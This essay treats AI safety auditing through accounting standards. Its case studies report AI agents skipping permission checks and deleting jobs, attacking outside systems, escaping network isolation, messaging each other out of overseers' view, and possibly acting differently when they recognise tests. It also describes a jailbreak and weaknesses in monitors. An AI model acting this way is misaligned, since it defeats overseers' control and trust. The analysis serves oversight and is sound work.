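However, caveats tend to become boilerplate. The IAASB warns that widespread use of emphasis of matter paragraphs may make them less effective, and readers will probably learn to skip the new sentence about guarantees too. A good rule for AI would be that a caveat doesn't count as adequate disclosure if another developer could paste it into its own report unchanged. This would rule out "Evaluations have inherent limitations" but allow a sentence giving the number of tests that the model recognised and the conclusions that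 depend on them.

Caveats can also leave a hard judgement to people less able to make it. An auditor who has spent months with the logs knows far more than an insurer who reads one paragraph about them. Under ISA 570, the auditor must decide whether the uncertainty is material and whether the plans are realistic, rather than leave those questions to the reader. A developer can avoid the same judgement by admitting a problem and then ignoring it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several of his objections in its August 2026 report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He is only one critic, but an auditor should look for this pattern.

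### A test for open questions

An auditor could ask three things about each open question before signing a clean opinion with a caveat:

1. Could the worst plausible answer make the developer's claim false?
2. Does something limit the harm until the answer arrives?
3. Has the developer named an owner, a deadline and a result that would make it withdraw the system?

If the worst plausible answer to an unresolved safety question would make the claim false, the auditor lacks the evidence to support the claim and has to modify the opinion, however openly the developer has disclosed the uncertainty. An answer is plausible if the evidence doesn't rule it out, and even a clean set of tests doesn't rule out rare failures.

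The other two requirements, limits and a plan for each open question, come from reactor and drug regulation and go beyond what accountants require. Under ISA 570, a company with no rescue plan might still get a clean opinion if it disclosed this. The criteria for an AI audit would therefore have to include both requirements, so that a developer without them could not claim to have met the criteria.

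| Open question | Developer's claim | Could the worst answer make it false? | Limits on harm | Owner, deadline and trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | "The risk from misalignment is low" | Yes | Weak | No credible deadline | No clean opinion |
| How capable is the model, if it has outgrown the tests? | "The model cannot replace our research staff" | Yes, until a harder test exists | Possible | Possible | Clean only after a harder test |
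| How often do the filters miss dangerous requests? | "Our safeguards screened all traffic" | No | Yes, in the example below | Yes, in the example below | Clean, with an emphasis of matter |

**Models that recognise tests.** According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the claims in its August report would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, such as acting deceptively without leaving signs in their written reasoning. But much of the evidence that they don't comes from tests, which a model might recognise. He thinks Anthropic is probably right for now and finds some of the other evidence reassuring. An auditor would need more than that, because it is plausible that the models have these capabilities, and most of the report's argument would fail if they did.

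Monitoring during real use could limit the harm, but Anthropic relies heavily on reading the model's reasoning, which a covert model would corrupt. The monitors can also miss real cases when the model isn't hiding anything. Anthropic's second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. A developer couldn't set a credible deadline either, because nobody yet knows how to show that a model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

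If Model M's developer made the same claim on similar evidence, the auditor should disclaim an opinion. The report could say: "We do not express an opinion on the developer's statement that the risk from misalignment in Model M is low. The developer's tests support this statement only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests. We could not obtain enough evidence that it does, and the developer's monitoring depends partly on the same assumption. The developer discloses this problem, but we would still need that evidence to express an opinion."

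The developer could still get a clean opinion on a more modest statement. It could report that its tests found no severe misalignment, that the model recognised a stated share of the tests as tests, and that the developer doesn't know how this affected the results. An insurer would probably learn more from that statement than from the word "low".

A capability test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can't measure how much more they could do. If a developer claims that its model can't replace its human researchers but the tests are saturated, it has no evidence for that claim, and the auditor can't give a clean opinion.

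Unlike test recognition, this problem has a known remedy, which is a harder test. Anthropic built one from problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Its most capable internal model scored 62.8%, according to thezvi, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. An auditor could rely on that gap after checking where the 85% came from and how much the score might rise with better tools. The developer would also have to set a date for the next test and a score at which it would restrict the model. The 22-point gap may not last long, since the internal model scored eight points higher than Mythos Preview.

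Model M's developer claims only that its filters screened all traffic, so no failure rate could make the claim false. The failure rate has not been measured, and this gap is fundamental to readers' understanding because they might assume that screened traffic is safe.

Suppose the developer lets only vetted laboratories receive detailed answers about pathogens, and explains its plan for measuring the failure rate in Note 7 of its statement. The auditor would test the restriction by trying to get such answers from an ordinary account. The auditor would also check that the person in charge has the staff, the budget and the authority to carry out the plan. The paragraph could then read:

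> **Emphasis of matter: unmeasured failure rate.** We draw attention to Note 7, in which the developer explains that it has not measured how often its filters miss dangerous requests. The head of safeguards will measure this by 31 December 2026, using 1,000 staged attacks. Until then, only vetted laboratories can receive detailed answers about pathogens. The developer will withdraw those answers from all users if more than 2% of the attacks succeed, or if it misses the deadline. Our opinion is not modified in respect of this matter.

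The figures are invented, and an insurer may think 2% is far too lenient, but the paragraph gives it a specific figure to object to and a date on which to ask for the result. If the developer had claimed that "the risk of misuse is low", the same unknown failure rate could make the claim false, and the auditor would have to refuse a clean opinion despite Note 7.

The auditor should also refuse to reissue the same paragraph a year later with a new deadline. A missed deadline is evidence that the developer lacked either the ability or the intent to carry out its plan. If the developer also failed to withdraw the answers as promised, Note 7 would have been misleading, and the auditor should state this in the next opinion.

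## How long does an opinion hold when the system can be retrained?

If the developer of Model M retrains it in October 2026, the auditor's report will describe a model that nobody uses any more. The auditor's opinion on whether the filters screened all traffic from January to June would still be correct, because retraining doesn't change what happened in those months. But an insurer who reads the report in October is pricing next year's risk, and an opinion on the old model may be of little use for that.

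METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's R&D risks appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covers. By late September, Anthropic already had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought this model gave the company a clear edge over its rivals.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A digital fingerprint of the weights file will show that the weights have changed, but many other changes can make an opinion out of date without altering the fingerprint.

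An opinion on a model's safety can depend on the safeguards around the model as well as its weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, the filters that stop dangerous requests and answers. An opinion on how well Fable 5 resists misuse would therefore not apply to Mythos 5.

A system's instructions and tools also affect how long an opinion holds. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitoring covered the agents, so Anthropic learned of them only from the damage.

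Access rules can fail even when the model hasn't changed. In another incident, contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers for about two weeks.

Longer tasks can also expose new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access. An opinion based on the earlier tests would have needed revising as soon as those failures appeared.

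The criteria can change as well. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An auditor who had confirmed a model was below the old threshold would have to examine it again under the new one, even if the model had not changed.

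### Conditions and expiry

An accountant dates an opinion and leaves readers to decide when it is too old. Brundage and colleagues want AI audit findings to lapse automatically. Each finding would state validity conditions, which are facts that must stay true for the conclusion to remain valid. When a condition fails, the auditor would flag or downgrade the finding until someone has reviewed the change. Findings could also have an end date.

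How often an auditor checks something would depend on how fast it changes. The auditor would review governance, safety culture and incident response in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as settings and the behaviour of the API. OpenAI planned a similar mix for its internal assessments in 2025, with automated tests and deeper reviews for models it updates without full retraining, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

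Automated monitoring works much better on settings than on behaviour, because a program can compare every server's settings with the approved ones, while behaviour usually has to be sampled. Anthropic's monitors read only 0.2% of some internal traffic, and rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened in that traffic. If there were 100 harmful actions, a monitor sampling at that rate would have an 82% chance of missing them all (0.998¹⁰⁰).

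Suppose Model M's auditor signs a report on 15 September 2026 with three conclusions:

- **Coverage:** the filters screened all traffic from January to June.
- **Blocking:** in each of the three products, the model and its filters together stop at least 95% of requests like the auditor's 1,000 staged requests for help with biological weapons.
- **Capability:** the coding agent can't complete the hardest hacking tasks in a named test.

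The coverage conclusion is about the past and needs no conditions. The report could attach these to the other two:

| Condition | How the auditor checks it | What lapses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every product runs the weights whose fingerprint is in the report | Automatically, whenever a server loads the model | Blocking and capability, for all products |
| Each product's standing instructions are unchanged, apart from dates, languages and brand names | Automatic daily comparison | Blocking for that product, and capability if it is the coding agent |
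| The coding agent has only the listed tools and permissions | Automatic daily comparison | Blocking and capability, for the coding agent |
| Both filters run on every request, at the listed version and threshold | A counter outside the filter system compares requests with verdicts every 15 minutes | Blocking, for the product affected |
| Nobody bypasses the filters except named testers, and contractors get no general exemption | Monthly check of every exemption | Blocking, for every product the exemption reaches |
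| Staff use the model only with the listed tools | Monthly check of a random sample of internal jobs | Capability, for internal use |
| The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours | Event-triggered review | Whatever the incident calls into question |
| The date is no later than 31 March 2027 | Calendar | Blocking and capability, for all products |

The end date is necessary because attackers may find new methods while the system stays the same.

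**A new system prompt.** The developer edits the chat app's system prompt (its standing instructions) to tell the model to answer scientists without warnings. The daily comparison finds the edit, and the blocking conclusion lapses for the chat app. The auditor runs the 1,000 staged requests again and restores the conclusion if the result holds up. The edit doesn't affect the coding agent or the API. But API customers write their own system prompts, so the auditor should have tested a wide range of them in the original audit.

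Suppose the developer puts the model through a further round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks and releases it under the same name. The fingerprint no longer matches, so both conclusions lapse for every product. The capability conclusion is the more doubtful of the two, because the training was meant to make the model better at programming. The new version could also behave worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. The auditor can reuse the test results for the filter on incoming requests, because that filter never depended on the weights, but needs to retest the filter on answers, because the model's answers have changed.

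If an engineer turns off the classifier that filters the coding agent's requests to make the agent faster, the counter should detect the change within 15 minutes. The blocking conclusion lapses for the coding agent as soon as the filter is off, which may be before the alert. The conclusions on the other two products still hold, but an insurer covering misuse of Model M as a whole should act as if all three had lapsed, because an attacker can use the coding agent.

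The main objection to automatic expiry is that frontier systems change often, so readers would mostly see lapsed opinions and learn to ignore the warnings. A developer might also delay a useful security fix to keep its opinion in force. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting, and they concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### Three existing rules for changes after approval

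The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for some changes in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that spots strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, provided the software still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed test. Under the ordinary rules, the maker has to apply again for a change outside the plan if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

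The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This means either a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act, or a change to the purpose the system was assessed for. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and this definition would be hard to apply to them. People use these models for almost anything, so there is no narrow purpose to change, and the developer may not know whether a change affects compliance until it has repeated the tests.

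US aviation rules class a change to an aircraft's design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the manufacturer must show that the altered aircraft complies with the rules. The rules also contain something close to a validity condition, because the manufacturer generally has to meet the latest safety requirements if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

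The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. Boeing certified it as a change to a design from the 1960s. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far an automatic flight-control system called MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the regulator's engineers didn't know. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

For Model M, a change plan looks like the best starting point. The auditor and developer could agree in advance that a new system prompt needs only the staged requests, while a new round of reinforcement learning also needs the hacking tasks and a test for deception. Such a plan is less reliable for a general-purpose model than for a stroke detector, which does one job with known right answers, because further training could make the model worse at something the plan doesn't mention. So the plan should also include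 aviation's question about whether the original assumptions still hold.

The auditor should compare each version with the last one that received a full examination, not with the version just before it. If ten updates each cut the blocking rate by one percentage point, each would look minor, but together they could take it from 98% to 88%.

### Facts that come to light after signing

Retraining an AI system makes an earlier opinion on it lapse, but if it turns out that a filter had been off all along, the opinion may need correcting. The same distinction applies in financial audits. If a company's warehouse burns down in April, a month after the auditor signed a clean opinion on last year's accounts, the accounts are still right because the warehouse was standing at the end of the year. But if the auditor learns in April that the warehouse was already empty in December, the accounts were wrong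 when the auditor signed.

The IAASB's standard on later events, ISA 560, doesn't require auditors to keep searching after they sign. But an auditor who learns of a fact that might have changed the report must discuss it with the company's managers and determine whether the accounts need correcting. If managers correct accounts they have already issued, the auditor checks the correction and what managers have done to tell everyone who received the old version, then issues a new report with a paragraph that points to the reason for the change. If managers refuse to act, the auditor must try to stop people relying on the old report. ISAE 3000 also requires auditors to respond to such facts, but its rule is much shorter.

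In the United States, the audit regulator's standard AS 2905 is more specific about withdrawal. The auditor first establishes that the information is reliable and that the fact existed on the date of the report. The auditor must act if the fact would have affected the report and people who would care about it are relying, or are likely to rely, on the accounts. Normally the company issues corrected accounts with a new audit report, but if its next accounts are about to appear, it can make the correction there. If working out the correct figures will take a long time, the company should immediately tell readers to stop relying on the existing accounts. If the company won't cooperate, the auditor tells the company, the regulators and the people known to be relying on the accounts to stop relying on the audit report.

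METR (2026) did something similar with its May review. Each of the two versions has an appendix listing the differences between them. This is good practice for AI audits because it shows readers exactly what changed.

The rule that auditors needn't keep looking for problems after issuing an opinion seems too weak for AI. One of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify the relevant transcripts until August. By then an auditor might have been working for another client for months. The contract should therefore require the developer to tell the auditor about such discoveries for as long as the opinion remains public.

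### Anthropic's missing classifiers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged.

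In its February risk report, Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company now says the risk in February was "low", not "very low" as it had written. According to rud.is, this correction applies to known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

If an auditor had signed a clean opinion on the February rating, assuming "very low" was precise enough to audit, the auditor would have had to act under AS 2905. The gap had existed since the previous May, it was serious enough for Anthropic to change its own rating, and the February report was still the latest one that readers had. The gap ended in April, but the public learned of it in August. If Anthropic understood the problem in April, the auditor should have pressed it to warn readers then that they could no longer rely on that rating, rather than wait four months for the next report.

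The auditor would then need to decide whether the corrected rating was sound. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the human users typed in the affected period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave, known as red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

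This is fairly reassuring, but an auditor would probably ask for more. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. The red-teaming transcripts are therefore a good place to hide real misuse, and staff read only 30 of the 378. Even if none of those 30 was concerning, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be, at 95% confidence. Reading the remaining 348 wouldn't take long. The auditor would also want to know how many planted examples Sonnet 5 could find and whether Anthropic still had every transcript.

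Anthropic acknowledges that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. An auditor should draw the same conclusion and check other exemptions before relying on the remaining controls. In Model M's conditions, the monthly check would have found a general exemption for contractors. The separate counter would also have caught the problem, provided the same setting couldn't switch off the counter.

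In the same report, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating for a different reason, citing recent cyber incidents and greater uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". An accountant would treat this as a new estimate and the change to the weapons rating as the correction of an error. But the January break-in happened before the February report, so an auditor would also have to ask whether the old misalignment rating was wrong when Anthropic published it.

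### Assuring the training instead of the model

If every new version voids the opinion, an auditor could instead examine how the developer trains its models. An opinion on the training process could cover every model that the process produced, as a type 2 SOC 2 report covers controls over a period.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An auditor could examine this documentation, which would ideally amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that a "north star" and admits how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment, while OpenAI's version addresses the earlier question of whether it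 is safe to continue training.

Many of the guidelines would leave records that an auditor could test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several, including:

- Reviewing training data for tasks that reward cheating.
- Preventing automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought.
- Storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.
- Attacking the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model trains, to find ways out.

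IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's proposed principles, several senior managers could each veto a training run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody answered a serious alert in time. The developer would also have to be able to trace where it had used a misaligned model's output, for example to generate training data or grade other models. This tracing would help an auditor identify which later opinions a newly discovered fault affects.

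By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). An auditor could check whether those reviews took place and whether anyone overrode them. An opinion might read: "In our opinion, the developer followed its published training procedure, in all material respects, in the four runs that produced versions 3 to 6 of Model M."

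An insurer could learn a lot about the developer's discipline from that sentence, but much less about version 6, because two models can go through the same procedure and turn out differently. Tests of the finished model revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse, and a record of careful training would not have been enough to show this. Reviews during development may also rely on old evidence. According to thezvi, when Anthropic decides whether its staff can start using a new model, most or all of the evidence comes from earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training.

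A developer can also follow its procedure while its safeguards have vulnerabilities it doesn't know about. OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October after tightening security. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. The list of checks may also be incomplete. thezvi objects that OpenAI's guidelines don't seem to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident if something stops it or the model gives up. An auditor could then report full compliance despite a growing number of failed attempts.

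OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. They would not have covered Anthropic's missing classifiers, Model M's new system prompt or the filter that the engineer switched off. An auditor could cover these by signing an annual opinion on the training process and a short opinion on each released version. The short opinion would lapse if that version's weights, instructions, tools or filters changed.

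## What difference does it make that a system can be withdrawn?

When an audit opinion lapses, readers lose a reason to trust the model, but the model keeps running until someone switches it off. Switching off a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer owns or rents, can take only a few hours. A regulator might approve a hosted model on weaker evidence than it would want for a bridge or a reactor, because it could have the model switched off if the approval proved to be a mistake. How much weaker the evidence could be depends on how much of the possible harm would stop once the model was off.

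### The expected loss from a mistaken approval

Let *p* be the chance that Model M has a serious flaw nobody has detected. The flaw does recoverable harm of *h* per month, and *T* is the number of months until someone finds it and the developer withdraws the model. During that time there is a chance *q* of irreversible harm, of size *L*. The expected loss from approving the model is then

*p*(*hT* + *qL*)

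As an example with invented numbers, let *p* be 2%, *h* 10 units a month, *T* 3 months, *q* 1% and *L* 100,000 units. The recoverable harm is 10 × 3 = 30 units, and the irreversible harm is 1% of 100,000, or 1,000 units. Multiplying the total of 1,030 by 2% gives an expected loss of 20.6 units, of which 20 come from the irreversible harm.

The argument for leniency holds for the other 0.6 units of expected harm, which are recoverable. If nobody could withdraw the model and the flaw did harm for 50 years, that figure would be 120. Suppose approval brings benefits worth 10 units. If all the harm were recoverable, approval would be worthwhile with up to a 33% chance of a flaw (10/30), but including the irreversible harm lowers that limit to about 1% (10/1,030).

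Faster withdrawal can reduce the irreversible part too. If irreversible harm is equally likely on every day, withdrawing the model after three days instead of three months cuts *q* from 1% to about 0.03% and the expected loss from about 20 to about 0.7. If almost all the risk is at the start, perhaps because a thief copies the weights on release day, *q* stays at 1% and the loss at about 20. A regulator therefore needs to know when irreversible harm would happen as well as how likely it is.

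*T* also includes the time it takes to find the flaw. A developer that can switch its model off in an hour gains little if it needs three months to notice the problem. Estimates of *T* based on past incidents are probably too short, because the flaws that are hardest to detect may not be in the records yet.

A regulator can weigh a possible loss against the benefits, but an auditor can't accept weaker evidence for an opinion just because the product is easy to switch off. Withdrawal matters to the auditor when the developer's claim depends on it, for example "the risk is low because we can withdraw the model within a day", or when an open question is tolerable only because withdrawal would limit the harm. In either case, the auditor has to check that withdrawal would work.

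### What withdrawal cannot undo

Anyone who has stolen a copy of the weights can keep running the model after the developer switches it off, so withdrawal would stop only the customers who follow the rules.

Switching off an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as stealing data or planting code on someone else's server. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even a quick response can come after the act. In July 2026, UK AISI contained unsanctioned activity by an OpenAI model about an hour after detecting it, according to OpenAI. The model had put attack code on a public server, although its setup didn't work.

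A developer can also cut off its customers while its staff keep using the model for research or coding, with broader permissions than any customer had. Cancelling a release doesn't delete the model either.

A withdrawn model can still affect its successors. If Model M wrote training examples for a newer model or graded its answers, the newer model may have picked up the same flaw, and retraining it could take months.

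Withdrawing a model takes it away from all customers at once, including those who depend on it. A hospital that has built its scheduling around Model M can't replace it quickly. The longer a system runs, the more customers build on it, so a developer may find it harder to withdraw a model whose flaw took a long time to appear.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

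*Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported the suspension seven hours after the letter arrived. *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* (the-geek.ru) puts the government's deadline at 90 minutes, but Anthropic's statements don't mention a deadline.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, the suspension prevented little harm. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but other researchers could check it by running the same prompts.

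Outsiders had far more say here than in any other case that year. Amazon's researchers found the problem, the government ordered the suspension, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted its controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

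The formula leaves out the harm caused by the suspension itself. Mythos 5's users were trusted partners doing defensive security work, and they lost access to it for at least two weeks. If regulators wrongly withdrew 10% of sound models, losing 5 units each time, the expected loss would be about 0.5 (98% × 10% × 5), nearly as large as the recoverable loss of 0.6 in the example.

Anthropic objected that the government would essentially halt new frontier releases if it applied the same standard to every developer. The company supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law. A regulator that acts on weak evidence will withdraw sound models more often, but waiting for proof will leave flawed ones running for longer.

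An agreed scale of severity would make the choice less arbitrary. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. An auditor would need something more definite, such as a score at which the developer must withdraw the model.

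### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI acted because of the attack and early signs that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

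OpenAI made these decisions itself. OpenAI (2026) describes a review that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw, with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also describes the assessment by METR and Redwood Research. The outside groups' job was to establish what had happened, not to decide when training could restart.

Warning signs had appeared much earlier. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, the first entry on what became an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw activity on the board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant the board was. Some of the delay therefore happened because information didn't reach the people with the authority to act.

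By August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that they stopped it manually about two and a half hours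 after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this counted as one of the most serious alerts, the shutdown took about two hours longer than OpenAI's rule allowed.

OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. When that assumption failed, the company abandoned the model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on the day of the incident, but OpenAI also says it decided on the wider pause after stopping the affected run, so an auditor would want the exact time at which each kind of work stopped.

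OpenAI also decided for itself that its repairs were good enough to resume. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

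### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on the evidence of its own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but the public doesn't know which two. Press reports don't mention any outside party with a say in the decision.

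The model had improved in one respect, giving up less easily on hard tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

The decision became public on 28 September, before the planned October launch. No customers depended on the model yet, so cancelling it was much less disruptive than withdrawing it would have been a few months later. No developer in these cases chose to withdraw a widely used model, so the cases give little reason to think a developer would do so when the evidence was ambiguous and the model was earning a lot of money.

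### Testing whether withdrawal would work

Suppose Model M's developer says it can stop all hosted use of the model within four hours. An auditor could test five things before relying on that statement.

| What the auditor tests | How | What would count against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Stages harmless incidents without warning, including at weekends, and times each from its start until a person confirms it | Long delays, or incidents that nobody notices |
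| Authority to act | Reads the written rules, then calls the person on duty at 3 am on a Sunday and asks what they could switch off alone | Staff need approval from an executive whose bonus depends on sales |
| A rehearsed shutdown | Watches the developer switch off a small share of live traffic, and all traffic on a test system | Agents finish their tasks or keep working passwords after the shutdown |
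| A list of copies | Compares the developer's list with storage records, computing bills and cloud partners' records | A copy that isn't on the list, including an old checkpoint |
| Notice to customers | Sends a test notice and asks a sample of important customers to switch to their backup | Customers have no backup, or contracts forbid an immediate shutdown |

Cloud partners are easy to overlook, but a developer hasn't withdrawn a model until it has switched it off on their platforms as well as on its own website. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it restored its own services first and then had to re-enable access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

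The auditor could also test whether the developer can withdraw a model from some users but not others. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Such controls might have let Anthropic keep serving its American customers, though they would require the company to collect more personal information.

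A few successful drills are only modest evidence that a system can be withdrawn reliably. If 20 independent drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Drills of an automatic stop are easy to repeat, so the auditor could ask for 300, which would lower that limit to about 1% if all of them succeeded. Full drills with staff are too disruptive to repeat that often.

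The drills also need to include doubtful cases, because staff who know they are in a shutdown drill know that the right answer is to shut down. In September, OpenAI's staff lost time because they weren't sure whether the run should have stopped. A better drill would mix realistic false alarms with staged incidents, then measure how often staff shut down in each case and how long they took.

If the evidence supported the developer's statement, the auditor could write: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that, throughout the six months to 30 June 2026, it was able to stop all hosted use of Model M within four hours of deciding to do so is, in all material respects, fairly stated." The four hours begin with the decision, so a regulator would still need the detection times to estimate *T*. The auditor should report the detection times separately, along with the share of staged incidents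 that nobody detected.

### Open-weight models

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. In July 2025, Altman indefinitely postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model for more safety tests. According to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, he said that the weights can't be recalled once they're out. The developer can close the download page or publish a corrected version, and careful users will probably switch, but attackers will keep the version that suits them.

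In the formula, *T* becomes the time until the model no longer matters, perhaps because newer models or better defences have overtaken it. If that takes three years and irreversible harm builds up at the same rate as in the first example, the chance of such harm rises from 1% to about 11%, and the expected loss from 20.6 to about 234. A regulator who tolerated a 1% chance of a flaw in the hosted version would have to insist on less than 0.1% in one that cannot be withdrawn, if the benefit were the same.

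Before release, the auditor would also have to test the model with its filters removed and after further training to stop it refusing dangerous requests. People who download the model can make both changes, so tests of the model as published would understate the danger. Making the audit opinion conditional on particular tools, instructions or filters would be of little use, because the developer can't enforce those conditions on other people's computers.

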